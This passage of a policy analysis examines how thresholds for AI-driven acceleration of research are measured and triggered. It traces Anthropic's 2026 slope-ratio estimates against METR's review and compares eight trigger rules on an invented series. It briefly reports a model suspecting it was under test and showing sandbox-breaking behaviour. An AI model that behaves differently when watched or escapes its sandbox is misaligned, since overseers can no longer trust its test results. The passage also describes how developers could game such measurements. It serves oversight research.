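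The regulator could replace the tasks and convert the old results. If the new suite changed every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same and one conversion factor would be enough. But in METR's revisions, the factors ranged from 0.43 for a version of GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5. Retesting the baseline models on the new tasks is safer, but METR retested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A rule with a fixed baseline therefore needs guaranteed access to old models, which no rule on growth rates has yet required.

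The ECI handles new benchmarks more easily because it can link them to old ones through the models that took both. But the mix of benchmarks still affects what the single score measures. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that used images. Adding more coding tests would raise those models' scores even if the models had not changed. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse. No single score can represent both orderings. A rule would have to fix the balance between skills as well as the formula, and developers would then know exactly which skills counted.

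## Anthropic's test for a doubled pace of progress in 2026

During 2026 Anthropic repeatedly tested its models against a threshold of a doubled pace of AI progress, using an index, a formula and a baseline it chose itself. Most of the year's estimates were just below the threshold. Anthropic at first attributed the acceleration to human research, then described it as a one-time jump, and in November concluded that the trend itself had become steeper.

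Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains how the company applies the threshold. Anthropic published the card on April 7, five days after version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model can reach the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress through automated research, for example by doubling the pace. Doubling the pace by hiring people or buying chips would not count. Anthropic wants to catch the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

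AI's own contribution is hard to measure, so Anthropic starts with the total pace of progress. If total progress hasn't accelerated, Anthropic considers it reasonably safe to conclude that AI hasn't caused an acceleration. If it has, the next step is to find out why. A high slope ratio was therefore a reason to investigate, and the decision depended on the findings.

### April: somewhere between 1.86 and 4.3

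Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect Anthropic's data to the public data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depended on the few that remained and had wide error bars.

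Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and keeping the middle 95 percent of the results. It also left out whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. The trend still bent upwards, but the size of the bend varied a lot, and Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. The card gives no false-alarm rate from the walk-forward check.

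The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that followed days later, helps explain the wide range. It put the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two months before Mythos Preview, and the old trend rises 2.3 points in two months. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, Mythos Preview gained 8.1 points instead of 2.3, a ratio of about 3.6. An earlier breakpoint spreads the same 5.8 extra points over more months, which lowers the ratio.

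The rate of 13.6 points a year came from the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. At one of April's breakpoints, the earlier slope was 15.5 and the later one 28.8. Dividing 28.8 by 13.6 instead of 15.5 raises the ratio from 1.86 to 2.1. The two baselines may not cover the same models, so 2.1 isn't a corrected result. But a difference of about two points a year in the baseline is enough to move the ratio across the threshold.

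The frontier-only rule had a large effect too. It excluded Opus 4.7, which was only 1 point above the old trend. An analyst who counted both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and dated them two months after Opus 4.6, would get a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 3.6. Anthropic's rule makes sense for a threshold about its most capable AI, but it leaves out evidence that the company's other models were still improving at the old pace.

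Outsiders who estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index thought it was roughly on trend. Todd could not get a clear explanation of why the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while more of the recent progress on Epoch AI's index comes from mathematics. Todd would give Anthropic's index more weight, because agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

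### Four reasons for not triggering the threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons why the bend in the trend did not mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research is sensitive. It gave external reviewers some additional detail.

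The next reason was that the trend up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. This is correct, but it is equally true of every new model. A company that relied on this reason alone could never find that the model under assessment had crossed the threshold, and would instead find out from the scores of later models.

Anthropic also argued that making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because new ideas require large experiments and therefore compute. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. The card doesn't give the formula, but a simple one would make the pace of progress proportional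 to a fixed power of productivity. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles the pace, the power is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

Finally, when Anthropic followed up on early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions proved smaller than first reported. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection effect, since it checked claimed contributions but not cases where a contribution had gone unnoticed.

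Anthropic gave the most weight to a more informal judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who concluded from daily use and conversations with employees that the model was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior staff. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they did after such a discussion about the previous model, but it did not do so this time.

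METR (2026) examined this kind of reasoning in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, published on May 8. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised the staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic did address that possibility in the April card. It considered such acceleration unlikely by default, and expected that any narrow skill powerful enough to cause it would be obvious.

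### June to September: a jump, then doubts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 9, 2026) describes the model's capabilities as "on the expected trendline of improvement". The company interpreted the model's AECI score as a level shift, with no further acceleration. METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's overall assessment of the model.

One more model was weak evidence for that conclusion. Mythos 5 came nine weeks after Mythos Preview. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, the expected gain over that time was 2.3 points, compared with 4.7 at double the pace. The gain's standard error, about 2.8 points, is larger than the difference between the two predictions. The June score fitted a level shift only slightly better than a doubled pace.

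Over the summer, evidence accumulated that AI was making Anthropic's researchers more productive. The company reported that in the second quarter, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Kwa presented this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagreed with. Even doubled output would make progress only about 14 percent faster, not twice as fast, if the pace of progress scales with output to the power of 0.19, as Anthropic estimated in April.

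Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it did so with noticeably less conviction, partly because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

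METR later reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could not give more detailed estimates because of Anthropic's redactions.

The autumn system cards contained higher figures than the June conclusion would suggest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. This may not be a real increase, because 1.5 was only a minimum. It is also unclear whether that minimum referred to total progress or to AI's contribution.

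### METR's estimate of 1.9

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews.

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That pace is about two years of Anthropic's earlier progress per year. METR also used other evidence to reach its broader judgement that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks.

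Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the AECI estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR called them Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022.

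METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share. AI's contribution had grown over time, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic could therefore have been right when it said in April that human research had produced the advances behind Mythos Preview, even if AI became the main cause of the acceleration later in the year.

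Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't carry over directly to a whole company. With an exponent of 0.19, a 12-fold gain in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6. But METR found the surveys and interviews consistent with AI having doubled the pace. A doubling would require a stronger link between productivity and progress than Anthropic assumed in April.

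### The Mythos 5.2 card and the stock market filing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's report. According to the system card, as quoted by Zvi, the company now estimated a slope ratio of 1.88, with a 95 percent interval of 1.62 to 2.28. The ratio was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits. Anthropic wrote that a change of slope now described the trend better than the one-time jump it had reported earlier. It still maintained that internal use of the model did not double its overall research progress.

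According to Zvi, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, the day after the release. The policy's threshold applies when the company observes "or expects" the specified acceleration. In the filing, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not made that finding about any current model. It also warned investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred, and might do so again.

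News coverage described the company's position more cautiously. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article on an amended filing, says that Anthropic might soon reach the threshold. It adds that the company had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still evaluating the data. The two accounts agree about current models, but only the wording Zvi quotes includes a determination that the company had met the threshold.

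One reason Anthropic gave in April for not triggering the threshold was that a ratio based on past progress could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute in the future. In November, the same distinction between past and future led Anthropic to trigger the threshold, because the expected ratio was high enough even though the observed ratio was still slightly below 2.

### New data and changed methods

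The table lists the estimates in order, with the main change each time.

| Date | Document | Slope ratio or speedup | 95% interval | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview card | 1.86 to 4.3 | None for the ratio | Range comes from three breakpoints |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 card | Same distance above the old trend | – | One more frontier model |
| September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 | – | Only a minimum |
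| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 | – | No unreleased models from METR's study |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Adds unreleased models |
| November | Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 | Narrower interval, similar estimate |

Anthropic's lowest April figure, 1.86, is almost identical to its November figure, but the evidence behind them is very different. In April, the whole bend in the trend came from a single new model, and the same data also gave a figure of 4.3. By November, the slope after the bend covered about a year and several frontier models.

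New data best explain the change from a level shift to a steeper slope. If the frontier had kept rising at 13.6 points a year, apart from one jump of 5.8 points in April 2026, a line fitted to evenly spaced scores from October 2025 to October 2026 would still be steeper than the old trend. Its slope would be about 1.5 times the old one if the two lines have to meet at the breakpoint, and 1.6 times if they don't. The 1.7 ratio in the Haiku 5.5 card was therefore only a little more than a single jump would produce.

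Zvi makes a similar point about the public models. From those alone, one could still argue that there was one step up with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That is much harder to argue when the unreleased models are included. If the frontier advanced at 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 points a year, it would be about 12 points above the old trend after a year, which is twice the size of April's jump.

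Including unreleased models is also a change in method, even though their scores are new data. Doing so can distort the slope if an analyst dates released models by their announcement and unreleased ones by the end of training. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, six weeks before it announced the model. If the newest model in a one-year comparison is dated six weeks early, a true ratio of 1.7 is measured as 1.9. Dating every model by the same event avoids the problem.

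The two November intervals differ even though their central estimates are nearly equal and they appeared within days of each other. The procedure is the likely reason. If Anthropic used the same method as in April, each refit used 80 percent of the benchmarks, so any two refits shared most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the variance across such subsamples is only 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of the variance expected from entirely new sets of benchmarks, so the spread is half as wide as it should be.

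The calculation gives only a rough correction, because a slope ratio isn't a simple average. Doubling the spread on a logarithmic scale turns Anthropic's interval of 1.62 to 2.28 into about 1.4 to 2.8, which is very close to METR's. It would also bring the share of refits at 2 or more closer to half. Even the wider interval would reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, because every refit uses the same breakpoint, models and dates.

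### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier

After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Zvi agrees and argues that the Mythos 5.2 card supports this. When nearly a third of refits reach 2, a company can't confidently say the true figure is lower.

Anthropic's better defence is that the policy concerns acceleration caused by AI, while the slope ratio measures all acceleration. On METR's central figures, the total pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, so AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. At the ends of METR's interval for the total, 1.5 and 2.8, the same share gives 1.4 and 2.4. At that share, the total ratio would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the pace. The central figures therefore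 put Anthropic below the threshold in October, but the interval is wide enough that it may well have crossed it.

This calculation compares the present pace of progress with the past pace. In August, Anthropic instead compared the pace with AI to what the pace would have been at the same time without AI. The two comparisons agree if progress without AI would have stayed at the old pace, but METR expected diminishing returns to make further progress harder. If progress without AI would have slowed to 90 percent of the old pace, a total ratio of 1.9 means that AI made progress 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If hiring and other improvements would have raised the pace by 18 percent without AI, then AI made progress only 1.6 times as fast.

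Total progress can stay steady while AI makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, so a slope ratio of 1 doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI. This weakens the screening test that Anthropic described in April.

Zvi and Anthropic also disagree about the burden of proof. Zvi treats the threshold as crossed once the company can no longer rule out a doubling, while Anthropic looked for positive evidence that AI had caused one. Zvi's standard suits the goal of catching a feedback loop early, but it would also have counted the threshold as crossed in April, when a single model and a two-month interval raised the ratio to 4.3. Anthropic's standard produces fewer false alarms, but the company may not recognise a real acceleration until months later.

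It may never be possible to say when the pace of progress doubled, if it did, because the individual scores are too uncertain to identify the month. An average ratio of 1.9 over the year to October 2026 could mean a steady pace of 1.9 times the old one, which never reaches 2. It could also mean a pace that rose evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old one and passed 2 around May 2026, between the Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 cards. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, which makes a steady pace less likely.

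METR warned that it may have overestimated the acceleration because its baseline, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, could have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 15.5 points a year instead of 13.6, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.7. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, lists two other reasons METR gave for a possible overestimate: causes other than AI, and the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought it might have underestimated the acceleration, because AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact.

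An earlier baseline would raise the ratio. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February, compared current progress with 2018–2024, while METR's broader judgement used a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. On Epoch AI's public index, the frontier's pace had already nearly doubled around April 2024. If Anthropic's own models followed a similar path, its pace in October 2026 was more than three times the pace before April 2024. But much of that increase came before AI did a large share of the research, so a comparison with 2018–2024 makes it even more important to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

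Outsiders can't make that separation themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to publish its conclusions and disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted material, and they did depend on it. METR acknowledged that this forces the public to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

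Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. In April, Anthropic had also withheld the evidence that human researchers were responsible for the bend. The public can therefore follow the dispute over the total ratio in some detail, but must trust METR and Anthropic on AI's share of that ratio.

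## Which threshold rules tolerate revision

Anthropic and Zvi looked at nearly the same estimates in November and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they disagree about whether a false trigger or a missed trigger is worse. A false trigger imposes a duty even though, on the revised data, the indicator had not crossed the threshold, while a missed trigger fails to impose the duty even though the indicator had crossed it. If the rule eventually responds, the duty is imposed late. Any rule based on real-time estimates will sometimes produce these errors, and changing the rule to reduce one usually increases the other.

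### When a duty should start

Suppose a regulator decides every quarter whether a duty applies. Let p be the probability that the indicator has crossed the threshold, C_false the cost of one quarter of unnecessary duty, and C_missed the cost of one quarter without a duty that was needed. Imposing the duty has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Leaving it off has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Imposing it is therefore cheaper when

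p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

The duty should start at a probability of 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and at 0.25 if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. At a probability of 0.32, the regulator should act if a miss is more than about 2.1 times (0.68/0.32) as bad as a false alarm.

Nobody has good estimates of how much harm these mistakes do in AI, but the harm clearly depends on the duty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that making developers register a model with the government has almost no downside, while rules that prevent deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis. So the same evidence can justify one duty and not another. If failing to register a dangerous model does 19 times as much harm as registering a harmless one, registration should be required once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 5 percent. If banning a harmless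 model does as much harm as allowing a dangerous one, a deployment ban should start at 50 percent.

False alarms also do less total harm when a rule covers few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute-based rules by arguing that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This argument supports a threshold near the frontier better than it supports the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which at least 33 models had exceeded by mid-2025.

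A company that sets its own threshold may use the wrong costs even if it is honest about the probability. It bears most of the cost of a false alarm, but the public bears much of the cost of a miss. Suppose a miss costs society three times as much as a false alarm, and the company bears the whole cost of the false alarm but only a quarter of the cost of the miss. Society would want the duty to start at a probability of 0.25, but the company would be better off waiting until 0.57.

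### Why a share of refits is not a probability

In November, 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits gave a slope ratio of 2 or more. The refits vary only the choice of benchmarks, so 0.32 does not account for other errors and is unsuitable for the formula. For example, if a dating error raised the ratio from 1.7 to 2.2, nearly all the refits could wrongly reach 2.

A high ratio is also not enough to meet the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it looks for a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The refits don't test whether the acceleration will last or whether AI caused it.

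METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Assume the true ratio has an even chance of being above METR's central figure of 1.9 and a 2.5 percent chance of being above 2.8, the top of METR's interval. If it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that the total pace has at least doubled, and about a 20 percent chance that the total ratio exceeds 2.25, the point at which AI's estimated share alone amounts to a doubling.

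Under the first reading of the threshold, the company should act if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and under the second, if it is more than four times as bad. Both figures are rough because METR was very unsure of AI's share. But the wording of the threshold changes the answer more than better refits would.

### Eight rules on one series

Simulations of AI threshold rules under data revision are hard to find. The closest recent study, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), is about how much decision-making authority an organisation should give an AI system. It runs several policies on the same simulated paths, with the same information. Its adaptive policy reduces the AI's authority when the evidence about its behaviour deteriorates and restores it when the evidence improves.

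The same approach works for thresholds on a small scale. The table gives an invented series for the pace of AI progress relative to a baseline. A duty should apply whenever the pace is at least 2, which in the revised data means quarters 6 to 10. Method A is the regulator's main estimate, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 0.5. Method B uses the same scores with a different breakpoint, and method C uses different tests. One model's score in quarter 3 is much too high, which affects methods A and B.

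| Quarter | A, real time | B, real time | C, real time | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
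| 11 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The next table shows how each rule would have performed. "Changes" counts how often the duty starts or stops. The last column adds up each rule's errors, counting each false quarter as 1 and each missed quarter as 3. Every rule except the two agreement rules uses method A.

| Rule | False quarters | Missed quarters | Quarters late | Changes | Cost |
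| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point estimate of at least 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Upper end of the interval at least 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of at least 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Two consecutive readings to start or stop | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Start at 2, stop below 1.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Two of three methods agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All three methods agree | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
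| Fixed number, reviewed in quarters 4, 8 and 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

One series can't establish a ranking, and a different one would change the order. It does show where each rule's errors come from.

If errors are symmetric, the point estimate reaches the threshold of 2 when the probability of a crossing is 50 percent, so a rule based on it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. It is also the least stable rule here, with six changes in twelve quarters. The upper end of a 95 percent interval reaches 2 when the probability is only 2.5 percent, which makes it the right trigger if a miss is at least 39 times as bad as a false alarm. In the example, the upper-end rule produces no misses, but it keeps the duty on for nine quarters when it was needed for only five. It does better than the point estimate if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

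**A set probability.** When a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives 0.25. With this interval, an estimate of about 1.83 gives that probability, so the rule keeps the duty on in quarter 9, when the estimate briefly dips to 1.9. It still produces the false alarm in quarter 3, because an interval for ordinary error doesn't account for one badly wrong score.

**Requiring two consecutive readings** removes the false alarm in quarter 3 but makes the rule miss quarters 6 and 7. If the errors in successive readings are independent, requiring a second reading lowers the chance of a false trigger from 22 percent to 5 percent when the true ratio is 1.8. When the true ratio is 2.1, it also lowers the chance that the rule starts the duty at the first opportunity, from 65 percent to 43 percent.

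Successive readings of the AI trend are rarely independent, because they share the same recent models. The Mythos 5.1 card repeated the June conclusion that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump. The Mythos 5.2 card then reversed that conclusion, even though two consecutive assessments had agreed on it. A second reading is stronger confirmation when it includes new models or different tests.

**Separate levels for starting and stopping.** This rule makes sense when starting or stopping a duty is itself expensive. Suppose either change costs S, for example because a company has to hire and train compliance staff. Looking one quarter ahead, the regulator should start the duty when

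p > (C_false + S) / (C_false + C_missed),

and stop it when

p < (C_false − S) / (C_false + C_missed).

If a false quarter counts as a loss of 1, a missed quarter as 3 and a change as 0.4, the duty starts when the probability rises to 0.35 and stops when it falls to 0.15. In the example, these probabilities correspond to estimates of about 1.90 and 1.74. Between those estimates, the duty stays as it is.

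A regulator can also make a duty slower to stop than to start. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes this for computer systems that run under changing policies. Restrictive changes take effect immediately, while permissive ones wait, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. This is a design principle, not a test result. If the regulator in the example started the duty after one reading of 2 but needed two lower readings to stop it, there would be three false quarters and one missed quarter.

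**Agreement among methods.** Requiring two of three methods to agree works well except in quarter 3, when A and B are wrong for the same reason and cause a false alarm. Requiring all three to agree prevents that false alarm but leads to three missed quarters. In April 2026, such a rule would probably have kept Anthropic's threshold from triggering because, as Todd notes, the public and internal indexes disagreed about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways, which guards against some artefacts of release timing, but an error in the underlying scores would affect all four.

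**A fixed number with scheduled reviews.** The duty applies to models above a fixed amount of training compute. At each review, the agency sets that number low enough to cover frontier models if the estimated pace is at least 2, and above them otherwise. The number doesn't change between reviews, so developers can plan, but the result depends heavily on when the reviews fall. With reviews in quarters 3, 7 and 11, the duty applies in every quarter when it should and in three when it shouldn't, for an error score of 3. With reviews in quarters 1, 5 and 9, the duty never applies, and the score is 15. These are the best and worst scores in the comparison, although the rule and the data are the same.

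More frequent reviews reduce the role of luck. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends checking at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs an update. But if the agency changes the threshold after every reading, the rule follows the point estimate again, with the same six changes. The agency would do better to review often and require stronger evidence for a change.

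All eight rules assume that each quarter's estimate is available in that quarter. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the company's August report covered events only up to July 15. Anthropic also acknowledges that its indicators lag and would not readily show very recent acceleration. If the pace has doubled, a three-month delay allows as much progress as six months used to.

### Who makes the measurement choices

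A company under assessment can easily defeat any of these rules if it can choose the method after seeing the results. Suppose the true ratio is 1.8 and ten reasonable methods give independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.25. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 1.4 and the highest about 2.2. A company that prefers the lowest and a critic who prefers the highest can both cite a reasonable method. Real methods share data, which usually brings their estimates closer together. Yet in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, two choices of breakpoint give Anthropic's April ratio as 1.86 and 4.28.

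Fixing the method in advance is the obvious remedy, but a fixed method can become outdated. The rule would specify which tests and models to include, how to date them, where to put the breakpoint, and what probability triggers the duty. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning so much that a law based on this advice would leave out some of the fastest growth in training compute.

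A regulator that changes its method can keep its results comparable by running the old and new versions side by side for several readings. It should also say whether it is changing the measurement or the threshold itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a change to the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give such actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold.

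Outsiders can tell a real change from a refit of the index only if Anthropic keeps its old datasets available. They also need a list of the benchmarks behind each score. The Mythos 5.1 card gives that model a score of 161.98, about 1.3 points above Claude Opus 5, with an interval nearly 11 points wide. Next to each score is a count, apparently of the benchmarks used: 46 for Mythos 5.1, 64 for Opus 5 and 97 for Mythos 5. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as more time to test the older models, but without the list, outsiders can't tell whether the missing results would have raised or lowered the newest score. METR set a useful precedent when it updated its review of Anthropic's February report by keeping the original available and describing the differences in an appendix.

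A company can lower its slope ratio by delaying a model's release. Suppose the old pace is 15 points a year, and four months after the breakpoint a company has a model that scores 10 points higher. If it releases the model then, the ratio is 2. If it waits two more months, the same 10 points are spread over six months and the ratio is 1.3. The company may use the model for its own research in the meantime. Dating models by their first substantial internal use removes the incentive to delay.

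A count of public releases would also permanently omit some models. Anthropic says it has no plans to release two of the models in its August risk report. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Zvi thinks Anthropic may have weakened the released model to stay below 2, but offers no direct evidence of that motive. Whatever the motive, a rule about AI research should apply to the strongest version that a company's researchers use.

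Several organisations now test Anthropic's models before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as testers of Mythos 5.2. It also reports that the model suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes test results a less reliable guide to its ordinary behaviour.

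Testing a model is different from checking a threshold decision. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, three tasks of its own, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence for METR's review of the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic provided an internal review and some results of its monitoring for research acceleration. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the company published it.

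*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the completeness problem, meaning that auditors need to know that nobody has withheld information that would change their conclusion. It suggests rewarding whistleblowers and accounting for all the compute a company uses, so that little is left over for undisclosed models. It also proposes an oversight body that could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeating the audit of a slope ratio would take fairly little work, since the second auditor would mostly need the scores, dates and code.

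Compute figures have a similar weakness, although compute is easier to define. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on what developers report. None has an independent technical way to confirm the figures or to make sure that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

### Formulas and judgement

A mechanical rule imposes the duty whenever the number crosses the line, which is how *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold. Such a rule is attractive mainly because a developer can work out before a training run which duties will apply. It also gives an official who wants to avoid a conflict with a powerful company less room to delay.

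*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes this position for the most drastic duty, a pause in development. It recommends compute over more complex measures because a pause needs a clear and consistent trigger, and because capability tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Regulators would use those tests to recalibrate the compute threshold over time, and would need the power to revise it quickly. By the cost formula, a false trigger does the most harm when the duty is a pause, so a crude trigger is harder to justify for a pause than for a reporting duty.

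Fixed thresholds are predictable when they are based on compute, but not when they are based on rates of progress. If a formula imposes a duty at a slope ratio of 2, a developer can't know in advance whether the duty will apply, because that depends on the next model's score and the next refit of the trend. The formula would be as rigid as other fixed rules but would lack their main benefit, predictability.

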